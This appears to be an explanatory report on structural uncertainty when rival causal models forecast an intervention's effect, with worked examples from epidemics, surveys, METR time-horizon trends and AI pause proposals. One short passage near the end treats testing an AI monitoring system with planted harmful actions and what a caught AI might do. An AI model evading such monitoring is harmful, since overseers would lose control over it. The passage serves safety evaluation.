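# Structural uncertainty in forecasts of intervention effects when causal models compete

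## The question and the concepts it needs

Structural uncertainty is uncertainty about which causes a model should include, which of them are linked, and what mathematical form each link takes. It matters most when someone uses a model to forecast the effect of an untried measure. Epidemiologists and climate scientists know the problem well. It is severe for people forecasting the effects of AI safety measures, because there are no past examples of the catastrophes they worry about.

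In an invented example, a regulator has one year's records on 2,000 factories. Half of them run monthly safety inspections, and 5 percent of those had a serious accident, compared with 10 percent of the other half. The regulator wants to know what would happen if it made inspections compulsory. In one analyst's model, inspections find faults before they hurt anyone, so the new rule would halve the risk at the uninspected factories. In another analyst's model, careful managers both arrange inspections and prevent accidents by other means, so forcing careless managers to hold inspections would leave the accident rate at their factories unchanged. Both models reproduce the records exactly.

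Kaptein (2025), in *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making*, gives an example from public policy. People who take part in a job training scheme are more likely to find work. Training may make them employable, in which case the agency should expand the scheme, or people with good prospects may be the ones who sign up, in which case expansion would achieve nothing. Kaptein complains that an analyst whose method favours one of these structures with 60 percent confidence will usually treat it as certain.

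Real models have disagreed in the same way. Chin, Ioannidis and colleagues (2021), in *Effect Estimates of COVID-19 Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions are Non-Robust and Highly Model-Dependent*, re-examined models that Imperial College London had applied to the pandemic. In one model, lockdown was the most effective measure in 11 European countries. In another, it had little or no benefit, because transmission was typically already very low when lockdown began. The data supported the second model better, so the two were not exactly tied.

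### Models, interventions and effects

A causal model is a description of what acts on what, precise enough that anyone can work out the outcome from the inputs. A gardener who thinks the tomatoes are wilting because the soil is dry has a causal model with one arrow, from soil to plant. In the formal version Kaptein uses, every variable has its own equation, V = f(PA, U), where PA stands for the variable's direct causes (its "parents") and U for chance and whatever else the model leaves out. The two factory models differ in the equation for accidents, which includes inspection as a cause only in the fault-finding model.

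An intervention sets a variable to a value, while an observation records the value it already has. Umbrellas in the street are evidence of rain, but handing out umbrellas does not cause rain. In the usual notation, E[Y | X = x] is the average outcome among cases that happen to have X = x, and E[Y | do(X = x)] is the average outcome if someone imposes X = x on every case. In both factory models, the observed accident risk is 5 percent where inspections take place. Imposing inspections on all 2,000 factories would give a risk of 5 percent under the fault-finding model but 7.5 percent, the average of the careful and careless halves, under the careful-manager model.

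To compute the "do" quantity, a modeller deletes every arrow leading into the variable, fixes its value and leaves the other equations unchanged, as *Counterfactuals and Policy Analysis in Structural Models* (2013) describes. The deletion matters because people rarely adopt policies at random. A laboratory that stops training after an alarming test result differed from its rivals before it stopped, so a plain comparison between them mixes the effect of stopping with the effects of whatever prompted it.

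The baseline is the outcome a model predicts without the measure. People easily confuse it with the situation before the measure. Suppose someone with a cold takes a remedy on day five and feels well on day eight. If the cold would have cleared by day nine anyway, the remedy saved one day, not three. The Imperial College projections of critical care demand followed what *The coronavirus response* calls a "without-and-with interventions" format, in which the projection without interventions is the baseline. The intervention effect is the outcome with the measure minus the outcome without it, with everything else left to respond as it would. In the factory case the baseline is 7.5 percent across all factories, so the effect of the new rule is a fall of 2.5 percentage points in one model and zero in the other.

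Even an excellent forecast of the baseline does not show what would happen with the intervention. *Toward World Models for Epidemiology* (2026) shows two simulated courses of one epidemic with identical histories up to the intervention. One follows what actually happened. The other adds earlier vaccine eligibility and stricter mask rules, and its peak in hospital admissions is lower and later. A method that only extends the recorded curve could not have produced the second course.

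Differences and ratios also need separate handling. Halving a risk lowers it by 5 percentage points if the baseline is 10 percent, but by 0.1 points if the baseline is 0.2 percent. Two models can therefore both predict a halving, yet predict absolute reductions that differ fifty-fold only because their baselines differ.

Calibration means choosing a model's numbers so that its output matches the evidence. A commuter who knows the trip takes 35 minutes might assign 25 to driving and 10 to traffic lights, but 28 and 7 would fit just as well. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Infectious Disease Mechanistic Models* (D'Agostino McGowan, Grantz and Murray, 2021) describes calibration as a loop of running the model, comparing its results with the data and changing the numbers until the fit is good enough. A good fit is weaker grounds for trusting a model than it seems. *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?*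 (Wood and Wit, 2021) points out that estimating what would have happened under another policy requires extrapolation, which demands much more of a model than matching the past.

An ensemble is a set of models that answer the same question but differ in structure. If three mechanics separately blame a dead car on the battery, the starter motor and the fuel pump, their diagnoses form a small ensemble. Müller, Padberg and colleagues assembled a larger one in *Uncertainty and inconsistency of COVID-19 non-pharmaceutical intervention effects*, where they applied nine competing statistical methods to Germany's pandemic measures. Modellers often also use the word for many runs of one model with different numbers, but that sense is excluded here.

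### Three kinds of uncertainty

Sampling error comes from having a limited number of cases. With 1,000 factories in each group, the 5-point gap in accident rates has a 95 percent interval of roughly 2.7 to 7.3 points. With 100,000 in each group and the same rates, the interval shrinks to about 4.8 to 5.2. More data of the same kind reliably reduces this uncertainty, but it doesn't resolve the regulator's dilemma, because the careful-manager model and the fault-finding model reproduce the more precise estimate equally well.

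Parameter uncertainty is ignorance of the numbers inside a model whose structure is taken as given. Sampling error contributes to it, and so does the trade-off the commuter ran into, where one number can rise while another falls and the fit stays the same. In *Stochasticity and Practical Identifiability in Epidemic Models*, Mattamira and Feldman (2025) fitted the simplest standard epidemic model, known as SIR, to the running total of cases in a population of 1,000. In this model, people pass from susceptible to infected to recovered. They found 100 pairs of transmission and recovery rates that fitted about equally well. They then applied the same hypothetical measure to every pair, cutting transmission by 60 percent one week after the first case. The reduction in the final number of cases ranged from slight to nearly 75 percent, even though the model's structure was the same throughout.

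More data of the same kind can help estimate parameters only if their values are recoverable in principle. Mattamira and Feldman distinguish such cases, in which noise makes the values hard to estimate, from those in which even perfect observations could not identify a single set of values.

Structural uncertainty remains even when every number is known. In an example from D'Agostino McGowan and colleagues, infections grow at a rate of 0.1 per day and people stay infectious for five days. Under the SIR structure, each early case then infects 1.5 others on average. If the model adds a five-day stage in which people are infected but cannot yet pass the disease on, the same growth rate implies 2.25. An outbreak shrinks once this figure falls below 1. This report extends their example with a measure that blocks 40 percent of transmission. The measure would lower 1.5 to 0.9, which would end the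 outbreak, but it would lower 2.25 only to 1.35, and the outbreak would keep growing.

Both structures can reproduce the same early growth, so choosing between them requires evidence on how long newly infected people take to become infectious, not more counts of early cases. More generally, additional data helps to choose between rival models only where they predict different data. Observationally equivalent models predict the same data as long as nobody intervenes, so no amount of data collected without an intervention can distinguish them.

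The usual error bars give little warning of this. D'Agostino McGowan and colleagues also ran the calculation with ranges of inputs from an early study of the COVID-19 virus. The SIR structure gave 2.8 new infections per case, with a 95 percent interval of 2.0 to 3.9. A more flexible structure with a delay before infectiousness gave 5.8, with an interval of 4.4 to 7.8. The intervals do not even touch, since each covers uncertainty about the inputs and neither covers uncertainty about the structure. (These researchers sort the field a little differently. They treat ignorance of the inputs and limits of the data as one category, and put chance in its own category, including the luck that makes two outbreaks of the same disease run differently. An expected effect averages over that luck.)

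### Fixing the quantity to forecast

Some forecasts disagree because the forecasters have answered different questions, not because they disagree about causes. Before forecasting an effect, forecasters need to settle five things: the exact intervention, the alternative it is compared with, the outcome, the time horizon, and whether other actors may respond. "A one-year pause in frontier training", meaning a year in which nobody trains AI models more capable than today's best, leaves all five open, even though it sounds specific.

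The first thing to specify is the measure, including what it stops and for how long. The open letter of March 2023, quoted in Villasenor's *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* (2023), asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic's delay of its next model lasts at least six weeks and covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Smaller experiments continue and will make up some of the lost time. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* proposes a "hardwired pause", which would halt production of chips that can train new frontier models, possibly for a decade or more, while existing models keep running. These would be different interventions even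 if each lasted one year. A year without large training runs delays capability by less than a year if research continues.

A forecaster must also choose which variable the intervention sets: the law ("a moratorium is in force") or the behaviour ("no such training takes place"). Villasenor argues that the United States government could not verify compliance with a national moratorium and would have to rely on companies' own reports. If he is right, setting the law could have a far smaller effect than setting the behaviour.

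The alternative against which an effect is measured matters as much. In the factory case, the fault-finding model gives compulsory inspection an effect of 2.5 points compared with the present, in which half the factories already inspect, and 5 points compared with a world without inspections. The same issue arises in pandemic research. Sharma, Mindermann and colleagues (2020), in *How Robust are the Estimated Effects of Nonpharmaceutical Interventions against COVID-19?*, studied models that estimate the effect of each policy. A co-author's page on the work, *npi robustness* (2020), defines such an estimate as the average additional effect of a policy on top of the policies already in place. A world without a pause may also contain a good deal of restraint. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* lists what Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive,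 wants in legislation, including independent testing and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help to build its successor. Estimating the effect of a pause added to those measures is a different question from estimating its effect where no other measures exist.

A forecaster might measure the outcome as deaths, serious security incidents, or the chance that humans lose control of an AI system. Villasenor worries about delayed benefits in medicine and education, which a forecast confined to accidents would leave out. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's case for slowing down, which is that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time to advance alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as intended. The specification should therefore include how developers use the time,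 because a year of safety work and an idle year may have quite different effects.

The time horizon can greatly change the estimated effect of an intervention, even when the model and the intervention stay the same. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI systems reach a dangerous level at the start of 2029, that each year from then on carries a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, and that a pause delays the start by one year and changes nothing else. By the end of 2030, the pause has halved the cumulative risk, from about 2 percent to 1 percent. By the end of 2050, it has reduced the cumulative risk from 19.8 percent to 19.0 percent, or by about one twenty-fifth.

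The effect of a pause also depends on how other actors respond. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a statement in July 2026 asking the US government to help prepare the means for a deliberate slowdown. According to Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*, one of their central arguments was that a company that slows down alone may let its competitors move ahead. A model that holds competitors' behaviour fixed estimates what the pause would do if they didn't respond. *Causal Impact of Masks, Policies, Behavior on Early Covid-19 Pandemic* (2020) splits a policy's effect into a direct part and a part that runs through changes in people's behaviour, and the intervention effect includes both. The split relies on an assumption the paper describes as strong, that the policy leaves every other relation in the model unchanged. A pause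 long enough to matter might well break that assumption, for instance by drawing new developers into the field.

### The two questions

Once the quantity is fixed, any remaining disagreement between models is about how the world works or the numbers that describe it, and is worth measuring. The spread of an ensemble is the distance between the lowest and highest intervention effects among its models. For the factories, the spread is 2.5 points and the average of the two effects is 1.25. When is the spread larger than the average effect, so that the choice of model matters more than the intervention?

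The other question, which is harder and more central, is whether an ensemble can bound the expected effect of an AI safety measure. To do so, it must give a lowest and a highest value with good reason to think the truth lies between them. The factory models span zero to 2.5 points of benefit. But managers who know an inspector is coming might stop making their own checks, causing accidents to rise. Neither analyst modeled this possibility, and the resulting effect would lie outside their range.

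Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, suggest that comparing several structurally different models "may be the most principled and defensible path forward" for AI risk. They add that models with very different estimates of harm may still agree on which measure helps most. They also concede that nobody can check such models against the catastrophes they describe, because those have not happened. Any confidence in the models' range of answers must therefore rest on other grounds.

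## Why models that fit the same data disagree about an intervention

Observations often determine only the combined effect of several causes, while an intervention changes one cause and leaves the others alone. Even with only two variables, models can divide the combined effect differently, match every observation, and still disagree about what the intervention will do.

### One correlation, many effects

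In an invented survey, people who exercise more are in a better mood. The researcher measures exercise (X) and mood (Y) in standard deviations from their averages, so both have mean 0 and variance 1. Their correlation is 0.5.

Two causal models can produce the same correlation of 0.5 between exercise (X) and mood (Y) but disagree about what happens when people are made to exercise more. If exercise improves mood and nothing else connects them, then Y = 0.5X + noise, where X has variance 1 and the noise has variance 0.75. Raising someone's exercise by 1 then raises their mood by 0.5. If instead a good mood makes people exercise, then X = 0.5Y + noise, and making people exercise does nothing for their mood.

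A hidden common cause allows many more answers. Suppose this cause, U, is also standardised and explains a quarter of the variance of exercise. Then X = 0.5U + E, where E is independent noise of variance 0.75. Mood may depend on both exercise and U, so Y = bX + cU + noise, where b is the effect the researcher wants to know.

Two conditions limit b. The correlation must be 0.5, which requires b + 0.5c = 0.5. The part of mood that comes from X and U also cannot vary more than mood itself, which requires b² + bc + c² ≤ 1. The first condition gives c = 1 − 2b. Substituting this into the second gives 3b(b − 1) ≤ 0, so b must lie between 0 and 1.

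At one end of that range, b = 0 and c = 1, so Y = U. The hidden cause U might be free time, which lets people exercise and, in this extreme case, entirely determines their mood. The covariance of X and Y is then 0.5 times the variance of U, or 0.5. Since X and Y both have variance 1, their correlation is also 0.5.

At the other end, b = 1 and c = −1, so Y = X − U. The hidden cause might then be stress, which drives people to the gym and also lowers their mood. Substituting for X gives Y = E − 0.5U. Its variance is 0.75 + 0.25 = 1, and its covariance with X is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, as required. Exercise here does twice as much good as the survey suggests, because people who exercise more also tend to be more stressed.

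Every value in between fits too. If the variables follow normal distributions, the correlation describes everything about how X and Y vary together, so the survey holds no further clue. Nor did the survey supply the figure of a quarter. If the hidden cause explained half the variance of exercise, the effect could be anything from −0.37 to 1.37, and even its sign would be in doubt. (How far assumptions of this kind can bound an effect is the subject of a later section.)

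### Graphs that observation cannot separate

Measuring every relevant variable doesn't necessarily remove the disagreement. *CAFE* (Han, Lin and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case with a treatment T, an outcome Y and a third variable X, with no hidden causes and a correlation of 0.5 between every pair. All six possible causal orders of these variables reproduce the data exactly. In the three orders where Y precedes T, the treatment has no effect. In the two where T comes first, raising T by 1 raises Y by 1/2. In the remaining order, X comes first, followed by T and then Y. X influences both, and raising T by 1 raises Y by 1/3.

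The last two answers differ because X has a different role in each. If X causes both the treatment and the outcome, it produces some of the correlation between them, and the analyst should remove that part by comparing cases with the same X. If the treatment changes X, which then changes the outcome, comparing cases with the same X would remove part of the effect the analyst is trying to estimate.

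*Structure Uncertainty in Causal Inference* (Strieder, 2025) explains when two causal graphs are observationally equivalent, meaning that observational data cannot distinguish them. A causal graph is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, and it implies that certain variables will be unrelated once others are held fixed. Two graphs that imply the same set of such facts are "Markov equivalent", and without further assumptions they are also observationally equivalent. Graphs are Markov equivalent exactly when they join the same pairs of variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and have the same unshielded colliders. A collider is a variable with arrows coming in from two causes, and it is unshielded if no arrow joins those causes.

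Colliders, which are shared effects of two or more causes, matter because they produce a pattern in the data that helps show which way causation runs. A car needs fuel and a charged battery to start. Across all cars, fuel and charge may be unrelated, but among cars that won't start, a full tank makes a flat battery more likely. A chain of causes produces no such pattern to show its direction. If A causes B and B causes C, then A and C are unrelated among cases with the same B, but the same is true if C causes B and B causes A, or if B causes both.

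Extra assumptions can rule out some of the models that fit the data equally well. For example, if all relations are linear and the noise terms have equal variance, the data determine the whole graph. A variable that nothing else in the system causes then has the smallest variance, so the analyst can start there and work out the rest. But the equal-variance assumption depends on the units. Recording exercise in minutes instead of hours multiplies its variance by 3,600 and could reverse the conclusion about which variable is the cause. Strieder sees a use for a weaker version of the assumption when the cause and outcome come from similar domains or are measured by the same machine, but it would be hard to defend for exercise and mood.

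Strieder and Drton (2023), in *Confidence in causal inference under structure uncertainty in linear causal models*, show that treating a structure learned from the data as certain, which Kaptein criticizes, produces intervals that are too narrow. The learned structure can easily be wrong, since even 12 variables allow more than 10²⁶ structures. Their method instead tests every possible effect size against all the structures and keeps the sizes it does not reject. In *Dual Likelihood for Causal Inference under Structure Uncertainty* (2024), they point out that the remaining values may form an interval plus an isolated zero. The exercise researcher might get "between 0.3 and 0.7, or exactly 0". The zero represents the possibility that mood causes exercise, which reporting only the middle of the interval would hide.

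Han and colleagues trained a neural network to represent such disagreement in its predictions. On their six-graph case, the predictions came closer to the correct three-way split as the sample grew from 50 to 1,000, but the extra data did not settle the disagreement. Their symmetrical setup implies equal weight on all six graphs, which gives an average effect of 2/9, a value that none of the graphs gives on its own.

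### One growth rate, two epidemics

Models can also disagree when they have the same graph and equations and differ only in their rates, as with Mattamira and Feldman's 100 pairs of rates. In their SIR model, while almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a daily rate equal to the transmission rate minus the recovery rate. Growth of 0.1 a day, which doubles infections about every seven days, could come from transmission of 0.2 and recovery of 0.1, or from transmission of 0.6 and recovery of 0.5. With the first pair, people stay infectious for ten days on average and infect two others, compared with two days and 1.2 others for the second.

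A government then cuts contacts by 25 percent, and transmission falls in proportion. With the first pair, transmission drops to 0.15, which still exceeds recovery by 0.05, so the epidemic keeps growing at half its former rate. With the second pair, transmission drops to 0.45, which is 0.05 below recovery, so the epidemic dies out. In general, growth after the cut is 0.1 minus a quarter of the original transmission rate. The measure ends the epidemic if transmission was originally above 0.4, but forecasters can't determine that from early case counts.

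How much this matters depends on the outcome. If 1,000 people in a very large population are infected at the start, about 400,000 would be infected on day 60 without the measure. With it, the number would be about 20,000 under the first pair and 50 under the second. The measure therefore prevents at least 95 percent of the infections present on day 60, whichever pair is right. Both pairs lead to much the same conclusion for a minister who wants to keep hospitals from overflowing for two months, but they lead to opposite conclusions about whether the measure will end the epidemic.

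This is parameter uncertainty within one structure, since only two numbers differ. Doctors could resolve it by finding out how long patients stay infectious. Letting the epidemic run would also resolve it, because about 80 percent of the population would be infected under the first pair of values and about 31 percent under the second, but by then it would be too late to act.

A change of structure is harder to detect. Suppose the second pair of numbers is known, but case numbers also affect behaviour, so that people voluntarily cut their contacts by 25 percent once the news becomes alarming. Early growth is still 0.1 a day, but the epidemic now turns down without government action, and a rule requiring the same 25 percent cut from that point on has no effect. Measuring the infectious period more precisely would not reveal this extra link, and neither would trying every possible transmission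 and recovery rate in the original model, which doesn't include it.

### Curves that part beyond the data

The mathematical form of a link causes the most trouble when forecasters extend a curve past its last observation. They do this with the time horizons published by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes about half the time.

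METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives three doubling times for this measure, depending on where the series starts. The table applies each to the longest time horizon in that release, 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The extrapolation is simple arithmetic, not METR's forecast.

| Models included | Doubling time | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | about 196 days | 19 hours | 70 hours |
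| From 2023 | about 131 days | 37 hours | 255 hours |
| From 2024 | about 89 days | 93 hours | 1,600 hours |

After two years, the first row gives a task length of less than two working weeks, and the last gives about 40 working weeks. Yet all three rows use an exponential curve and differ only in which past models count as relevant. The measurements are also uncertain. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, and only 5 of the 31 longest tasks have measured human completion times; the other times are estimates. Changing the set of tasks shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

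Changing the shape of the curve can make a much larger difference. The curve's shape was central to a 2025 dispute over *AI 2027*, an AI Futures Project scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Its supporting forecast gave about 40 percent probability to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05, and so on. Infinitely many doublings take 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, so the curve reaches an infinite time horizon within four years.

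A computational physicist who writes as titotal attacked the forecast that June in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. The critique points out that the date of infinity doesn't depend on the starting point at all. AI systems that could manage only a nanosecond of human work in 2025 would get there at the same moment as systems that could manage 15 minutes. (A defender could treat the curve as an approximation over a short period, as titotal acknowledged, and the forecast did switch to another method above a certain threshold.)

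Then titotal fitted two curves to METR's 11 data points. The first was a version of the superexponential curve, and the second was a gentler curve that also grows faster than an exponential. Both had three adjustable numbers and fitted about equally well. By 2030, the first gives an infinite time horizon and the second a few months. The critique also sketches six scenarios that arguably fit the record, if there are plausible reasons to discount some of the data points. In these, the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and as cheaply, ranges from mid-2026 to never.

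Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, accepted several of the criticisms, agreeing to drop one argument for the superexponential curve and conceding that a widely shared graph did not represent the model. He had already released a revised version that treated the 10 percent figure as uncertain and moved his median date for a superhuman coder about two years later, to 2030. But the forecasters still considered faster-than-exponential growth plausible, even without counting any help that AI gives to AI research. They also defended publishing the best model they could build, arguing that it exposed their reasoning and gave others something to criticise and improve.

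That is a good reason to publish a model, but it doesn't make one curve more credible than another. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* attributes much of the dispute to different views of how closely a forecast should match past data. A stricter standard would have counted against some curves, including AI 2027's central superexponential curve, which fitted past data badly in titotal's reconstruction. It would not have helped anyone choose between titotal's two fitted curves, since they matched past data about equally well.

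New data has since narrowed the range of plausible models. METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023, 107 to 161 days, excludes the long-run figure of 196 days. A forecaster who now works at METR wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the 2019–2025 rate implied a time horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026, and that forecasts made a month earlier already felt much too conservative.

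It is less clear whether the faster rate will last. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) accounts for a sizable share of spending on computing power. This prediction concerns the cause of the growth as well as its rate, and it changes the estimated effect of an intervention. If a measure stopped all progress for a year, the time horizon at the end of that year would be 17 times shorter than the baseline with an 89-day doubling time, but only 3.6 times shorter with a 196-day one. If growth is about to slow, a halt would reduce the time horizon by less than the recent trend suggests.

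### Why interventions are the hard case

Predicting mood from exercise doesn't require knowing which causal model is true. Every model that fits the survey gives the same best guess for a person who exercises one standard deviation more than average, which is a mood 0.5 above average. The survey determines only the sum b + 0.5c. A programme that makes people exercise changes X without changing their free time or stress, so its effect depends on b alone. Likewise, early case counts in an epidemic determine the transmission rate minus the recovery rate, but reducing contacts changes only the transmission rate.

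Interventions also push systems into conditions that nobody has observed. Suppose a bridge has carried loads of up to 10 tonnes and sags one millimetre for each tonne. A model in which the sag keeps increasing at that rate fits the records perfectly, and so does a model in which the bridge collapses at 12 tonnes. Both make the same predictions for ordinary traffic, but for a 20-tonne lorry the first predicts a 20-millimetre sag and the second predicts collapse. An engineer deciding whether to let the lorry across would look for other evidence in the drawings and in laboratory tests of the steel.

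An intervention can create combinations of values that are rare in the data, even if each variable stays within its usual range. The survey may include people who exercise a lot and people with no free time, but very few who belong to both groups. A compulsory exercise programme would create many such people. A model can fit the whole survey well and still be wrong about them, because the survey had too few people like them to affect the fit much.

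### How much of the doubt would more data remove?

An interval for an effect may be wide because the sample is small, or because several causal models would fit even a perfect sample. Most methods report a single interval that combines these two sources of uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Causal Decision Making via Effect Bound Decomposition* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separates them.

The method begins with all the data distributions that are statistically compatible with the sample. For each one, it finds the interval between the lowest and highest effects that any causal model reproducing that distribution could give. These intervals overlap. Values in all of them form an inner region, which further samples of the same kind will probably not eliminate. Such samples might eliminate the outer band, which contains the values that lie in only some of the intervals.

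Suppose the researcher in the exercise survey knows that the hidden cause explains a quarter of the variance of exercise. With 100 people and an observed correlation of 0.5, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.34 to 0.63. The inner region for the effect then runs from 0.19 to 0.88, and the outer band extends it down to −0.21 and up to 1.08. With 10,000 people, the inner region runs from 0.02 to 0.99, and the outer band extends it to −0.02 and 1.01. The larger sample removes nearly all the sampling uncertainty, but the interval for the effect is still about one unit wide.

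The inner region grew because it contains only values that the data already show cannot be ruled out by collecting more, and a larger sample shows this for more values. Rahman and colleagues saw the same pattern in American data on whether having more than two children affects a mother's chance of working. They estimated the share of mothers who would work if all of them had more than two children. With 1,000 families, the inner region ran from 0.20 to 0.87, and with all 92,000 it ran from 0.14 to 0.87. The outer band's total width shrank from 0.16 to 0.04. The width of the whole interval, inner region and outer band together, therefore fell only from 0.83 to 0.77 with 92 times as much data.

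Data on an instrument, something that shifts the cause but affects the outcome only through it, helped more. Here the instrument was whether a family's first two children are of the same sex, which is a matter of chance but makes parents more likely to have a third. Without the instrument, the inner region for the effect of a third child on the probability of working ran from −0.57 to 0.36, using all 92,000 families. With the instrument and only 2,000 families, it ran from −0.33 to 0.22, although the smaller sample widened the outer band.

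Rahman and colleagues read this result as suggesting a negative effect, in line with an earlier estimate of −0.12 from a method with stronger assumptions. That reading seems too strong, since the inner region runs from −0.33 to 0.22 and so contains zero and many positive values. Under their own decision rule, the analyst would measure something else before acting, because more of the same data will probably not settle the sign when zero lies well inside the inner region.

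The method also takes the causal graph as given. It isolates the uncertainty that comes from hidden common causes at known places in the graph, not from doubt about where the arrows go. Someone who considers several graphs possible would have to repeat the analysis for each, and the combined range would be at least as wide as the range for any one graph.

### Data that can separate the models

Experiments are the most direct way to choose between the models. Random assignment removes every arrow into the treatment, so the researcher observes the effect of the intervention instead of inferring it. Suppose the exercise researcher takes 200 people and randomly picks half of them to exercise one standard deviation more than the rest. The difference in average mood will be about 0, 0.5 or 1 under the three main models, with a margin of error of roughly 0.28. The experiment can therefore distinguish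 between the models, which a survey of 10,000 people could not do.

An experiment can guide a decision about a treatment without identifying the whole causal graph. In the six-graph case of Han and colleagues, a large enough experiment on the treatment would show whether its effect is 0, 1/3 or 1/2. If the effect were 0, three graphs would remain possible, but a person deciding whether to use the treatment could ignore the differences among them because all three imply that it has no effect.

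Natural variation can stand in for an experiment when chance, or something close to it, has shifted the cause. The sex of a family's first two children is one example. A new gym that happens to open near some of the people in the exercise survey might be another. Rain would be a poor choice because it may lower people's mood directly as well as keep them from exercising. The data cannot fully confirm that an instrument affects the outcome only through the cause, so using one replaces an assumption about hidden causes with a different assumption, ideally one that is easier to defend.

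Measuring the intermediate steps is often the only practical choice. A survey that also asked about free time and stress could test the two extreme stories about exercise. For the epidemic, following a few dozen patients from infection to recovery could distinguish a ten-day infectious period from a two-day one, which thousands of early case reports can't do. To find out whether people cut their contacts without being told to, researchers would need records of movement or contacts from before any rule took effect.

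For AI safety measures, most of the useful evidence will have to be of this intermediate kind, since nobody can run a trial with catastrophe as the outcome. For example, a laboratory could plant harmful actions in a test and count how many its monitoring system catches. The count would distinguish between models that disagree about the catch rate, but not between models that disagree only about what an AI system does after being caught. Applying the result to much more capable systems would again mean extrapolating beyond the data.

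## Choosing and weighting the models

An ensemble's estimate depends on which models it includes and how much weight each one gets. In the exercise survey, exercise has an effect of 0.5 on mood under one model and no effect under a rival. An analyst who includes only the first model reports 0.5, while one who includes both and weights them equally reports 0.25. The survey provides no basis for preferring either estimate.

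### How ensembles come about

Most ensembles consist of whatever models people happen to have built. In climate research, for example, modelling centres run their own models on agreed inputs, and other researchers pool the results into what climate scientists call an "ensemble of opportunity". People have spent years trying to make each model accurate, but nobody chose the models to cover the range of possible answers. A mechanism that is fashionable or easy to program may therefore appear in many of them, and any mechanism that nobody has modelled gets zero weight.

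An analyst can instead design an ensemble by starting from one model and changing one structural choice at a time, so that any change in the forecast has a known cause. However, this method can miss choices that matter only in combination. Suppose a hospital has mains power and a backup generator. Someone who switches off the mains, restores it and then switches off the generator will see the lights stay on both times, and might conclude that neither supply matters. Testing every combination avoids this mistake, but with five yes-or-no choices it requires 32 models instead of six.

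A third approach is to list every structure the variables allow. If there are no hidden causes or feedback loops, two variables allow three graphs (an arrow either way, or none), three variables allow 25, and five allow 29,281. When the list gets too long, analysts may keep only the models that fit nearly as well as the best one. Both of titotal's fitted curves would pass this test. Even a full list covers only the variables the analyst thought of, so the three graphs of exercise and mood leave out free time and stress.

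### Why ten models may count for two

Models that share code, data or assumptions tend to be wrong together, so agreement among them adds little evidence. Similarly, if ten friends recommend a restaurant because they all read the same review, their advice is worth little more than one recommendation.

If every model's error has the same typical size and the errors of any two models have correlation r, averaging n models reduces the random error as much as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. Ten models with r = 0.5 are therefore equivalent to about 1.8 independent models. Adding more models of the same kind hardly helps, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1/r, which is 2 here.

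Climate scientists including Reto Knutti and Gab Abramowitz have studied dependence between models. Some climate models share an entire atmosphere or ocean component, and some centres contribute several versions of one model. Two models may agree because they share a mistake or because they are both right, so similar output is only a hint of dependence. Researchers therefore also look at where the code and data came from.

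AI risk models are an extreme case. A modeller searched the main online forums for AI risk and found eleven models with enough numbers to reproduce. One was a 2021 model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which multiplies the probabilities of six steps leading to catastrophe. The other ten came from reviewers of Carlsmith's work, who put their own numbers into his structure. The eleven models can show how much people disagree about the numbers, but they count as only one model when assessing whether the structure is right.

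Standardising the field could make models even more dependent on each other. Jackson and colleagues discuss building AI risk models from shared parts, such as a common list of the steps in a cyberattack. This would save effort and make results easier to compare, but it would also copy any mistake in a shared part into every model that used it. Models would also share mistakes if their numbers came from large language models, another option the researchers consider, because these systems learn from overlapping text.

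Whether models give independent forecasts of an intervention's effect depends on how they link the intervention to the outcome. Two pandemic models might share nearly all their code but still offer competing accounts of a lockdown's effect, because they represent people's reactions to it differently. If two separately developed models both take the lockdown's effect from the same survey, their forecasts of that effect are not independent.

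### Ways of setting the weights

The simplest method gives every model the same weight. It needs no data and leaves little room for manipulation, but the result depends on what the analyst counts as one model. Weighting Han and colleagues' six graphs equally gave an average effect of 2/9 (0.22), whereas weighting the three distinct answers (0, 1/3 and 1/2) equally would give 5/18 (0.28).

Bayesian model averaging starts with a prior weight for each model, which expresses how plausible it seemed before the data came in, and then rewards the models that made the data probable. For data D and models M₁, M₂ and so on, the new weight of model k is

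P(Mₖ | D) = P(D | Mₖ) P(Mₖ) / Σⱼ P(D | Mⱼ) P(Mⱼ)

and the averaged effect is the sum of each model's effect times its weight. The term P(D | Mₖ) averages over all the parameter values that the model allows, so a flexible model that could have produced almost any data earns less credit for producing these.

Suppose one forecaster gives a 30 percent chance of rain every day and another gives 80 percent, and it then rains on 60 days out of 100. That record is about 6,200 times as probable under the second forecast as under the first. If the two forecasters started with equal weights, the second now has more than 99.9 percent of the weight, and the averaged forecast is almost exactly 80 percent, even though it rained on only 60 percent of the days.

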